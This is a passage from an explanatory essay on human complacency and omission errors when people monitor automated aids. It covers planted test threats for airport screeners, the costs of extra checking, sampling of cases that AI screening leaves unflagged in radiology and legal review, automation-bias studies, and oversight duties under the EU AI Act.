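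A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. They found that reliability grew with the number of threats as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If reliability is 0.7 at 100 threats, it takes about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The average screener at this airport would need up to five months to reach 0.8 and most of a year to reach 0.9. An employer who planted one test case a week would need more than three years to reach 0.8, and by then the person's monitoring might have changed.

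Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on fictional threats predict how well they detect real ones. They used covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. The scores predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests on 474 screeners. Earlier evidence was less consistent. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, Mitroff and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis in 2017 but found none in a second set of data.

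The mixed results are less worrying than they look. The 474 screeners faced an average of about two and a half covert tests each, too few to judge any one person reliably. When one measure is that noisy, its correlation with another will be low even if both depend on the same skill. The new result comes from a single airport, but its fictional-threat scores are based on far more data than most workplaces could collect.

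Screeners say they sometimes spot a fictional threat because it looks artificial. If that were common, they might become good at finding bad editing rather than real threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this with 83 professional screeners, who each searched 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat. Threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when they seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe.

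Badly aligned threats had only a small effect on scores. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% rather than 11.7%. They put the share of artificial-looking images at about one in six, whereas Buser and colleagues, citing the same earlier survey of screeners, put it at about a third. Even if the higher figure were right, most planted threats would pass as real. The problem was worst for loose items in a tray, where 45% of images looked artificial, compared with 7% for bags and other luggage. Airports could therefore avoid much of it by planting threats in luggage rather than among loose items.

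### Does planting threats improve detection?

Buser and colleagues found that screeners who catch more fictional threats also tend to catch more real objects, so fictional threats can be a good test of screeners. But all of the screeners worked with fictional threats, so the comparison can't show whether any of them would have done worse without that practice.

To find out, an airport would have to switch the software off on some lanes, or in some months, and run covert tests with it on and with it off. Suppose screeners caught 75% of real objects without planted threats and 85% with them. The airport would need about 250 covert tests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the improvement were from 80% to 85%, it would need about 900 in each. The airport in the 2025 study contributed fewer than 1,200 tests in four years. Screening might also be less secure while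 the software was off.

Planted threats do not stop attention from flagging within a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport checkpoint screeners became worse at detecting fictional threats after ten minutes when the workload was high, even though the threats appeared throughout. Airports also address this decline by rotating screeners. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, roughly the time participants in the 1993 flight simulation took to become complacent. Planting threats may be better suited to preventing the slow loss of vigilance over months than the fast loss within a shift.

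### Planting misses behind an aid

The screeners at that airport also differed from the operators in most of the experiments on omission errors because their X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection. When they overlooked a threat, it could not have been because they took the lack of an alert to mean the bag was safe. The airport evidence shows that an employer can plant test cases in real work for years and obtain useful scores, but it doesn't show how people respond when they believe an aid has already checked each case. They might pay less attention to planted cases as well as real ones.

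An employer who uses planted cases to reduce omission errors has to make sure that the automated aid doesn't flag them. If a bank adds fictional frauds to its incoming payments and the software flags most of them, the clerk gets more practice in responding to alerts but hardly any in searching the payments that the software has passed. The bank therefore has to add the fictional frauds after the software has screened the payments.

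Suppose the bank plants a fictional fraud in 1% of the 24,000 unflagged payments that its clerk handles in a year. That adds 240 planted frauds to about 12 real ones. If she opens 5% of payments at random, she will open about 12 of the planted frauds and miss the other 228. If the bank told her promptly about each planted fraud she missed, she would hear about one roughly every working day.

Such feedback would correct the bias that lets trust in the software recover too far. The clerk's experience would include the software's misses that she had overlooked, so a long quiet spell would no longer look like proof that the software catches everything. She would know that the bank was planting frauds, as screeners know that their employer tests them. Her expectation of planted misses would stay correct for as long as the bank kept planting them, whereas a student's may be wrong outside the laboratory.

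## What do the interventions cost, and when are they worth it?

Every remedy for omission errors takes time or attention from something else. For example, a clerk who has to deal with 240 planted frauds a year has less time for other payments. A remedy's value therefore depends on what people give up as well as on how many more events they catch. Some researchers also doubt that rarely checking a good aid is a mistake.

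### Can it be right to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling people complacent just because they had missed something. If an aid seldom fails, the best strategy may be to check it seldom, and someone who does so will sometimes miss a failure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

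Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to compare how often people look at an instrument with how often they should. The best rate depends on how often the instrument shows something important, how long the sign stays visible, how much a missed event matters, and what else needs attention. They called monitoring at the best rate *eutactic*. By this standard, someone is complacent only if they look less often than this.

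Suppose a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds, as in the flight simulations, and a pilot with other tasks does best to check it every 30 seconds. Even if she follows that schedule perfectly, she will see only a third of the malfunctions that the aid misses. The 1993 participants whose aid had constant reliability also caught about a third, so we can't conclude from that rate alone that they were complacent. Participants whose aid varied in reliability caught far more, which shows that closer monitoring was possible but not that it was worth the effort.

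Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, recorded the eye movements of 65 engineering students during a 30-minute flight simulation. Four groups had an aid that showed a red alert when it detected a malfunction in the engine gauges, and a fifth group had no aid. Students with the two best aids looked at the gauges less and at the tracking task more. They also caught a smaller share of the malfunctions that the aid missed, though this difference was not statistically significant. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

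| Aid's reliability | Malfunctions the aid missed | Share of these the student caught | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 3.8 |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 3.5 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 2.5 |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 1.5 |

The students with the best aid caught the smallest share of the malfunctions it missed, but they and their aid together missed the fewest malfunctions, and they had more attention left for tracking. Moray and Inagaki would expect sensible people to monitor a better aid less closely, although the experiment can't show whether the students reduced their monitoring by the right amount.

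### Measuring the checks themselves

Manzey's group in Berlin responded to the objection by recording what people checked as well as what they missed. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings a student would need to verify the aid's diagnosis, then calculated what share of them the student had opened. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. The researchers could therefore identify poor checking while the aid was still working properly, without inferring it from the error.

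But the list contains the readings a person needs to be certain of a diagnosis, and certainty may not be worth the effort. Manzey and colleagues found that students carried out 97.6% of the necessary checking steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to be sure. The students may have been weighing effort against risk, as Moray and Inagaki would recommend, or they may just have found the harder checks tedious.

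The response is weaker for omission errors. Bahner and colleagues counted how many displays students opened per minute while the aid was silent, but they had no optimal rate to compare this with, so both groups could have been checking too little, or the exposed students could have been checking more than the task warranted.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best strategy for a flight simulation by assigning costs to different ways of dividing attention. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the idea that more reliable automation needs less checking, and the result probably depends on the costs they assigned.

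When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. They may have been slow to learn how to divide their attention rather than increasingly willing to neglect the gauges. Poor monitoring can therefore be a real problem even when it isn't caused by complacency.

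### When does extra checking pay?

Extra checking is worth its cost when

r × d × H > c

Here r is the number of events the automation misses per hour, d is the fall in the chance that the person also misses the event, H is the harm from a missed event, and c is the hourly cost of the extra checking.

Suppose an aid misses one event every 20 hours, so r is 0.05. Let d be 0.62, the drop from 80% to 18% in Bahner and colleagues' small experiment. The intervention then prevents 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.031 missed events per hour, or about one every 32 hours. It is worthwhile if the harm from a missed event is more than about 32 times the burden of an hour of extra checking.

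The difference in display openings gives a rough idea of that hourly cost. Exposed students opened 4.63 more displays per minute than warned students, or about 278 more per hour. If each takes one second to read, the extra checking takes 4.6 minutes an hour. For an operator who costs $40 an hour, that is about $3.10 an hour, so each saved event costs roughly $100.

If the aid fails one-tenth as often, the same checking catches one otherwise missed event in about 323 hours, at a cost of roughly $1,000. That is worth paying to catch an engine fire, but not a mistaken $200 payment.

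These figures are probably too favourable, because the value of d is so uncertain. With a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 80 percentage points, the intervention could save one event in anything from 25 to 100 hours, even at the higher failure rate. And d was 0.62 only at the first miss. By the second, the warned students had nearly caught up, and d was 0.04:

| The aid misses one event every | Hours per event saved if d = 0.62 | Hours per event saved if d = 0.04 |
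| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours | 32 | 500 |
| 200 hours | 323 | 5,000 |

If operators learn from their first real miss, failure exposure prevents about 0.62 of a missed event per trained operator once, and little after that, rather than one event every 32 hours. An employer should then compare that single benefit with the cost of the training plus the extra checking before the first miss. If the training costs $100 per person and the aid fails every 20 hours, the extra checking adds about $62, and the training is worthwhile if a missed event costs more than about $260. If the aid fails every 200 hours, the extra checking adds about $620, and the threshold rises to about $1,160.

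The 32-hour figure is more appropriate where operators never find out what they missed, since they can't learn from their misses. But these operators go long stretches without a known failure, and the effect of training probably shrinks as those stretches get longer. So if an aid fails a tenth as often, the harm needed to justify training may be more than ten times as large.

The condition also applies to each additional check, not just to checking as a whole. An operator who never looks at the gauges gains a lot from looking once a minute, but one who already looks 15 times a minute gains very little from a sixteenth look. The best rate, which is the eutactic rate, is the one at which another look would cost as much as it is expected to save.

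### Slower work and neglected tasks

The $3.10 covers only the time spent looking, and the experiments provide little evidence about what people neglected in order to look. Bahner and colleagues gave their students two side tasks that could have shown this, but they report neither the results nor whether the exposed students handled faults more slowly.

Onnasch and colleagues measured a neglected task more directly, although they varied the aid's reliability and did not test a remedy. Students with the least reliable aid eventually watched the gauges about as much as students with no aid. Their average tracking error rose from 117.6 to 126.9 over the half hour, while every other group's fell.

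But this group ended up no worse than the rest. In the last ten minutes, all five groups had tracking errors between 124.6 and 129.6. The students with the worst aid had started unusually well, so some of their decline may have been a return to normal. The evidence for extra effort, which comes from the change in where they looked, is firmer than the evidence for harm to their tracking.

Manzey and colleagues measured speed, side tasks and workload, but they were comparing types of aid, not remedies. Students whose aid carried out the repair once they approved it took 20.9 seconds on average to approve the right one. Students whose aid gave only a diagnosis took 28.3 seconds and spent longer checking it. Six of the 14 students in this slower group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with five of 14 in the other group. The extra time gave no detectable protection, though some of it went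 into choosing and ordering the repair rather than checking the diagnosis.

Students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment with planted failures opened more displays after an early failure without taking detectably longer, so some extra checking may take little time. Accountability had a clearer drawback in Wilkins's experiment, where participants who expected an interview treated about three fewer of their own patients. The Navy-sponsored experiments also measured switching losses from handovers.

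Costs could also rise during a shift. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that attention declines over time however expert or motivated a person is, and that employers should design systems around this limit instead of relying on training or willpower. If so, an operator who maintains a high rate of checking for 100 minutes may not be able to do so for eight hours, and an employer may need to pay for breaks or a second operator.

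### False alarms and distrust

People who search harder for problems may also report more problems that don't exist. In the earlier example, a bank clerk opens 1,200 unflagged payments a year and catches 0.6 frauds. If she wrongly stops just 1% of the payments she opens, she delays 12 honest ones a year, or 20 for every fraud she catches. A fuller version of the break-even condition would add the cost of these false alarms to c.

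The flight simulations are a poor guide to how many false alarms the interventions cause, because their gauges made false alarms unlikely. The life-support simulation required more judgment, but Bahner and colleagues do not report how often students declared a fault when there was none.

People might also become so distrustful that they ignore a good aid. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment suggests how much accuracy they would lose. While the aid was working, aided students diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly at the first attempt, compared with about 91% for unaided students. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. Assuming that all the aided students who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the real fault, ignoring the aid would improve overall accuracy only if it was wrong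 more than about one time in five.

An aid has to be quite unreliable before it makes sense to ignore it. In a 2007 analysis of 22 studies, cited by Onnasch and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon found that people did worse with automation than without it once its reliability fell below about 70%. In Onnasch's own experiment, even the group whose aid was 69% reliable detected more malfunctions than the unaided group.

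There is little sign that failure exposure drives people that far. Bahner and colleagues did not report trust ratings, but the students they exposed to failures accepted the wrong diagnosis about as readily as the others. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust largely recovered. People may also keep using an aid despite a low opinion of it. Onnasch's students estimated the best aid's reliability at 87% when it was 94%, yet they relied on it enough to watch the gauges less.

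Planted cases could do more damage to trust because there are so many. If the bank adds 240 planted frauds to the 12 real ones that its software misses each year, a clerk who can't tell them apart might think the software misses 21 times as many frauds as it does. The bank can avoid this by telling her after each case whether it was planted, just as airport screeners are told which threats were fictional. She can then keep looking for planted frauds without dismissing the software's alerts.

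### Defensive checking and misplaced blame

Accountability could also lead people to choose checks that are easy to justify over those most likely to find a problem. Doctors sometimes order tests mainly to protect themselves from complaints, and operators could do the same. A clerk who expects questions about large payments might open every payment over $50,000, even if most fraud involves small ones. Such defensive checking raises c without improving d much.

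The experiments provide hardly any evidence of how common defensive checking is. To measure it, a researcher would have to record which cases accountable people examined and compare them with the cases most likely to contain a problem.

Even honest checking may not be worth much if accountability doesn't change how often people miss things. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making professional pilots accountable, so the estimate of d for these pilots is too uncertain to justify much expense. A few questions after a flight might still take little enough time to be worth trying, but a system of logs, interviews and penalties would need better evidence.

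Penalties can also be unfair when an operator couldn't reasonably have seen the failure. The pilot who looks at a gauge every 30 seconds misses two thirds of the ten-second malfunctions that the aid doesn't flag. If her employer set that schedule, or gave her other tasks that required it, punishing her for those misses would be unfair and would not show her how to do better. She could catch more only by neglecting something else. Similarly, a clerk who has time to open only 5% of payments is not to blame for every fraud in the rest.

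Investigators can easily treat such cases as complacency. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined from 2005 onwards, but Aerossurance warns that this may partly reflect how convenient the label is. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back from a job without incident while trains were running, so they did the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that they had been complacent, but it is unclear from this whether they had overlooked the danger or accepted it.

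Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, recommends asking that question directly. If an operator overlooked an automation miss because she didn't realise the aid could miss that kind of event, she may need training that includes such failures. If she knew but judged her other work more urgent, her manager has to decide whether she was right, which more training would not settle.

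Blame also makes the break-even calculation harder. An employer can estimate r only if people report the misses they discover, and an operator who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. If misses go unreported, the aid will appear to fail less often than it does, and extra checking will seem less worthwhile.

Sometimes a better design would cost less than any of the three remedies. If the gauge stayed red until somebody acknowledged it, instead of resetting after ten seconds, the pilot who looks every 30 seconds could see every malfunction without looking more often. Some faults need a faster response, but where a half-minute delay does little harm, an employer should probably change the display before asking anyone to check more often.

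## Do the interventions carry over to AI that screens cases before a person sees them?

A gauge that stays red until someone acknowledges it helps only if the operator can see it. In the monitoring experiments, people could always see the gauges, even if they had to click to open a display. AI that screens cases can prevent this, because it sorts scans, documents or job applications before anyone looks at them, and people may then see only what it selects.

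The laboratory results should apply fairly well to AI tools that leave all the information visible. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, for example, still shows the rest of the image, so the radiologist can check it much as a pilot can check gauges. The results are harder to apply to image triage in hospitals and document review in lawsuits.

### Cases that nobody opens

Triage software might examine brain scans as they arrive and move any that seem to show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the other scans, but later. If the software misses a bleed, that patient waits behind people with less urgent problems. A careful radiologist will see the bleed when she reaches the scan, but that may be three hours too late.

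In a lawsuit, a firm may have to search a million emails for the ones that relate to the dispute. Software ranks the emails by how relevant they seem, and lawyers read from the top down to a cutoff. If an important email falls below the cutoff, nobody reads it, however careful the lawyers are.

Accountability and training with failures are meant to make people look more often or more carefully, so people first need access to the cases the AI didn't flag. Suppose a lawyer expects to justify her review to a judge, and her training included an important email that the software had ranked near the bottom. She has good reason to distrust the software's cutoff, but she can't check the emails below it if the firm's system doesn't show them or the client won't pay her to read them.

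In triage, people also need access to unflagged scans in time to act on them, because an audit next week won't help a patient who is bleeding now. A hospital could instead limit how long any unflagged scan waits for a person to read it, which would reduce the harm from a miss even if nobody suspected one.

Screening software may also reassure people more than a silent aid does, because it often gives every case a score. A score of 2% looks like the result of an examination, so a doctor may find it harder to question than a light that stayed off. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk score as evidence that a patient is safe. Aviation researchers have studied much the same thing as "reliance" since the 1990s, though the framework's description of the problem as almost entirely overlooked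 may be true of research on clinical AI. The framework proposes a theory but does not test it.

### Reading a sample of the unflagged cases

When an AI screens 100,000 scans or emails, people can't take over the whole task for a while, as an operator can take over monitoring a row of gauges for ten minutes. The nearest equivalent is to have people read a random sample of the cases the AI didn't flag.

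Suppose 1% of 100,000 cases are critical and the AI flags 94% of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it raises no false alarms. The people who read the sample recognise 80% of the critical cases they open:

| | Cases | Critical cases among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the AI | 940 | 940 |
| Not flagged | 99,060 | 60 |
| Random 10% of those not flagged | 9,906 | about 6 |
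| Recognised by the readers | | about 5 |

The readers open about 2,000 cases for each critical one they find, which takes nearly 70 hours at two minutes a case. They still don't find 55 of the 60 missed cases. Even if they read all 99,060 unflagged cases, they would overlook 12 of the 60.

As a way of catching misses, then, random sampling is poor. It is much better at showing how many there are:

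estimated misses = critical cases found / (share of unflagged cases read × readers' sensitivity)

Five finds give an estimate of 5 / (0.1 × 0.8), or about 63 missed cases, close to the true 60. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily have produced two finds or nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 146 missed cases, so the AI might be missing anywhere from 2% to 13% of critical cases. If the 100,000 cases are one month's work, a year of sampling would produce about 58 finds and narrow the range to 4.6% to 7.7%.

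The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many misses the readers find, and hardly at all on how many cases they leave unread. Suppose a larger organisation has ten million cases with the same proportions, and its AI misses 6,000 critical ones. If its readers also open 9,906 unflagged cases, they will again find about five misses, so their estimate of the miss rate will be as precise as before, even though nearly all of the 6,000 misses will remain uncaught.

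Lawyers already sample the documents below the cutoff in this way and call it an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant, and people can easily mistake it for the miss rate. In the example, only 0.06% of the unflagged cases are critical, but the AI has missed 6% of all critical cases. If critical cases were rarer, the elusion rate would look more reassuring even if the AI still missed 6% of them.

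The estimate also depends on knowing how accurate the readers are. Only about one unflagged case in 1,650 is critical, so the prevalence effect is likely to make them miss more. If the readers recognise 50% of critical cases but their manager assumes 80%, they will find three on average, and she will estimate 38 misses instead of 60. She could measure this rate by inserting test cases. False finds raise the estimate. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless case in 1,000 as critical adds ten false finds to the five real ones, so a second person needs to confirm each find before it counts.

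Regular sampling might also make a radiologist or a lawyer more vigilant afterwards, but the handover experiments give little reason to count on this. The employer gets the estimate either way, and a trainer can use every confirmed miss as a real example for failure exposure.

### Choosing which cases to read

Readers can catch more misses if they choose unflagged cases by score instead of at random. Most screening software scores each case and flags those above a threshold, so a case just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one near zero. Suppose half of the 60 missed cases are in the tenth of unflagged cases with the highest scores. People who read that tenth instead of a random one would find 24, or one for about every 410 cases they open.

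They would learn nothing about the other 30, which the AI scored as clearly harmless. Those may be the most worrying misses, since they suggest a kind of case that the AI can't recognise. An organisation could split the readings, for example by spending 80% on high-scoring cases and the rest on a random sample of the others. On the same assumptions, readers would find about 20 misses. The random sample would usually contain none, and any miss found there would represent about 56 missed cases. Targeting therefore catches more misses but makes the estimate less precise.

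Disagreement between radiologists and AI programs can also help find missed cases. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations for bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists and three AI programs all judged 3,517 of them negative. Adjudicators reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds. Both radiologists had missed eight of these, but at least one program had flagged each of the eight. That is one such bleed for every 48 examinations reviewed, a far better yield than the one in 2,000 in the example, although bleeds were also much more common in this group than critical cases are in the example.

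The 3,517 unanimous negatives were not adjudicated, so any bleed that all five overlooked is missing from the study's count. The method also relied on radiologists reading every scan. A law firm that can't afford to have people read everything could compare two programs and open the documents that only one selected, but programs trained on similar data may well miss the same documents.

### Recent experiments with AI

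Most recent experiments on how people check AI show participants the AI's output and measure how often they accept its mistakes. These experiments mainly study commission errors, so they provide indirect evidence about missed cases.

The largest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the values themselves to control the mistakes. They made the first three values either all correct or all incorrect, then measured performance on the last seven, four of which were incorrect.

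In Beck's study, three early mistakes by the AI made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the rest of its output. This may not count against failure exposure. An experimenter had told the Berlin students who benefited from exposure how well they had detected faults, but there is no sign that Beck's workers received such feedback. Without it, anyone who accepted the three wrong values would have gone on believing that the AI was doing well.

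A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference either. Workers didn't have to justify their answers to earn it, so this was not a test of accountability. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small. The types of mistake workers missed support the first explanation. They caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. More effort won't help people who can't recognize a mistake, and the same would be true of people who read unflagged scans or contracts.

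The researchers also required some workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong ones but also left more correct ones alone, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). The effect would be more harmful in sampled review. A reader who has to write a report on every missed case she finds has a reason to let doubtful ones pass, and even a few matter when the sample has only six critical cases. Where this is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the values and another correct them.

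Specialists make commission errors with AI too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI's estimates. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 were correct and 38 were wrong.

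Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. That figure could be too low or too high. The 560 include estimates where this error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among estimates at risk must be higher. But experts' estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the threshold without the AI. No group repeated the task without it, so the number is unknown.

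Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, though how much varies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

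An experienced reader who can dismiss a false mark may still overlook an unmarked tumour. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* comes closer to this problem because it documents carcinomas that pathologists missed under the AI's influence. It identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable and suggests showing people how confident the AI is in each result. A confidence rating could direct attention to doubtful slides, as a score just below the threshold can, but it would not help with a cancer that the AI labels benign with high confidence.

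Some evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. So people don't always defer to AI, at least when their job requires them to read every case. But the AI found about as many cancers as human first readers and raised more false alarms, so the second readers may have corrected more false alarms than misses. Final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8%, than with a human first reader, at 85.0%.

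None of these studies tested whether accountability, exposure to failures or handovers help people catch findings that an AI has left unmarked. A researcher could test this by adapting Skitka's design to scans, using an AI that fails to mark a few tumours, and adding each intervention in turn.

### Finding polyps after working with AI

Sampled review also assumes that people can still recognise a critical case without help. A study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera, suggested that regular work with AI may weaken this ability.

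Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

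| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study is observational, so it can't show that the AI caused the fall in detection after it arrived. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence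 in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients than before they had it, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. The results would look like this if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little, or if the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for part of the loss. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a group of doctors who worked through the same months without any AI.

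If the AI was responsible, it may have changed how the doctors search. Doctors with nearly three decades of practice are less likely to have forgotten in three months what a polyp looks like, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, which resembles the sparse scanning of the air traffic controllers who missed conflicts. They also suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused without the AI. Search habits might recover faster than a lost skill, but nobody has shown how to restore them. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

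The centres' doctors regularly worked on days when the AI was off, which was in effect a scheduled form of adaptive task allocation. If those days were enough to maintain a habit of searching, detection on them should not have fallen. This is only weak evidence against handovers, since the fall has many other possible causes, and the study did not measure whether doctors noticed polyps that the AI had missed. But a hospital shouldn't assume that occasional days without AI will prevent a decline in its doctors' detection.

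### The legal duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Skitka's lesson on automation bias did not detectably reduce omission errors, but more recent evidence is a little more favourable to education in general. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy a target identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets, who learn about AI as part of their studies, were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who did the same task. But the academy selects its cadets and teaches them many other things, so their lessons on AI may not explain the difference.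 The cadets were also given advice they could question, so the experiment doesn't show that awareness makes people search for what an AI has passed over.

Relying on awareness also puts the burden on the person using the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue from case studies that the system's design and the organisation's rules matter too. To check documents below the cutoff, for example, a lawyer needs a system that lets her open them and firm rules that give her paid time to read some of them.

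The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, which gives much triage software nearly two more years.

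The duty probably won't apply to some screening systems. Annex III covers AI that helps courts research facts and law, but a private firm's document review is unlikely to count. The annex's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so the bank clerk's software may not be high-risk either.

Software that screens job applicants is on the list. An employer could tell its recruiters about automation bias without letting them see the applicants the software rejected. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override a system's output, but a recruiter can't override a rejection she never sees. If regulators take this requirement to include access to rejected applications, it may prevent more omission errors than the awareness requirement does.
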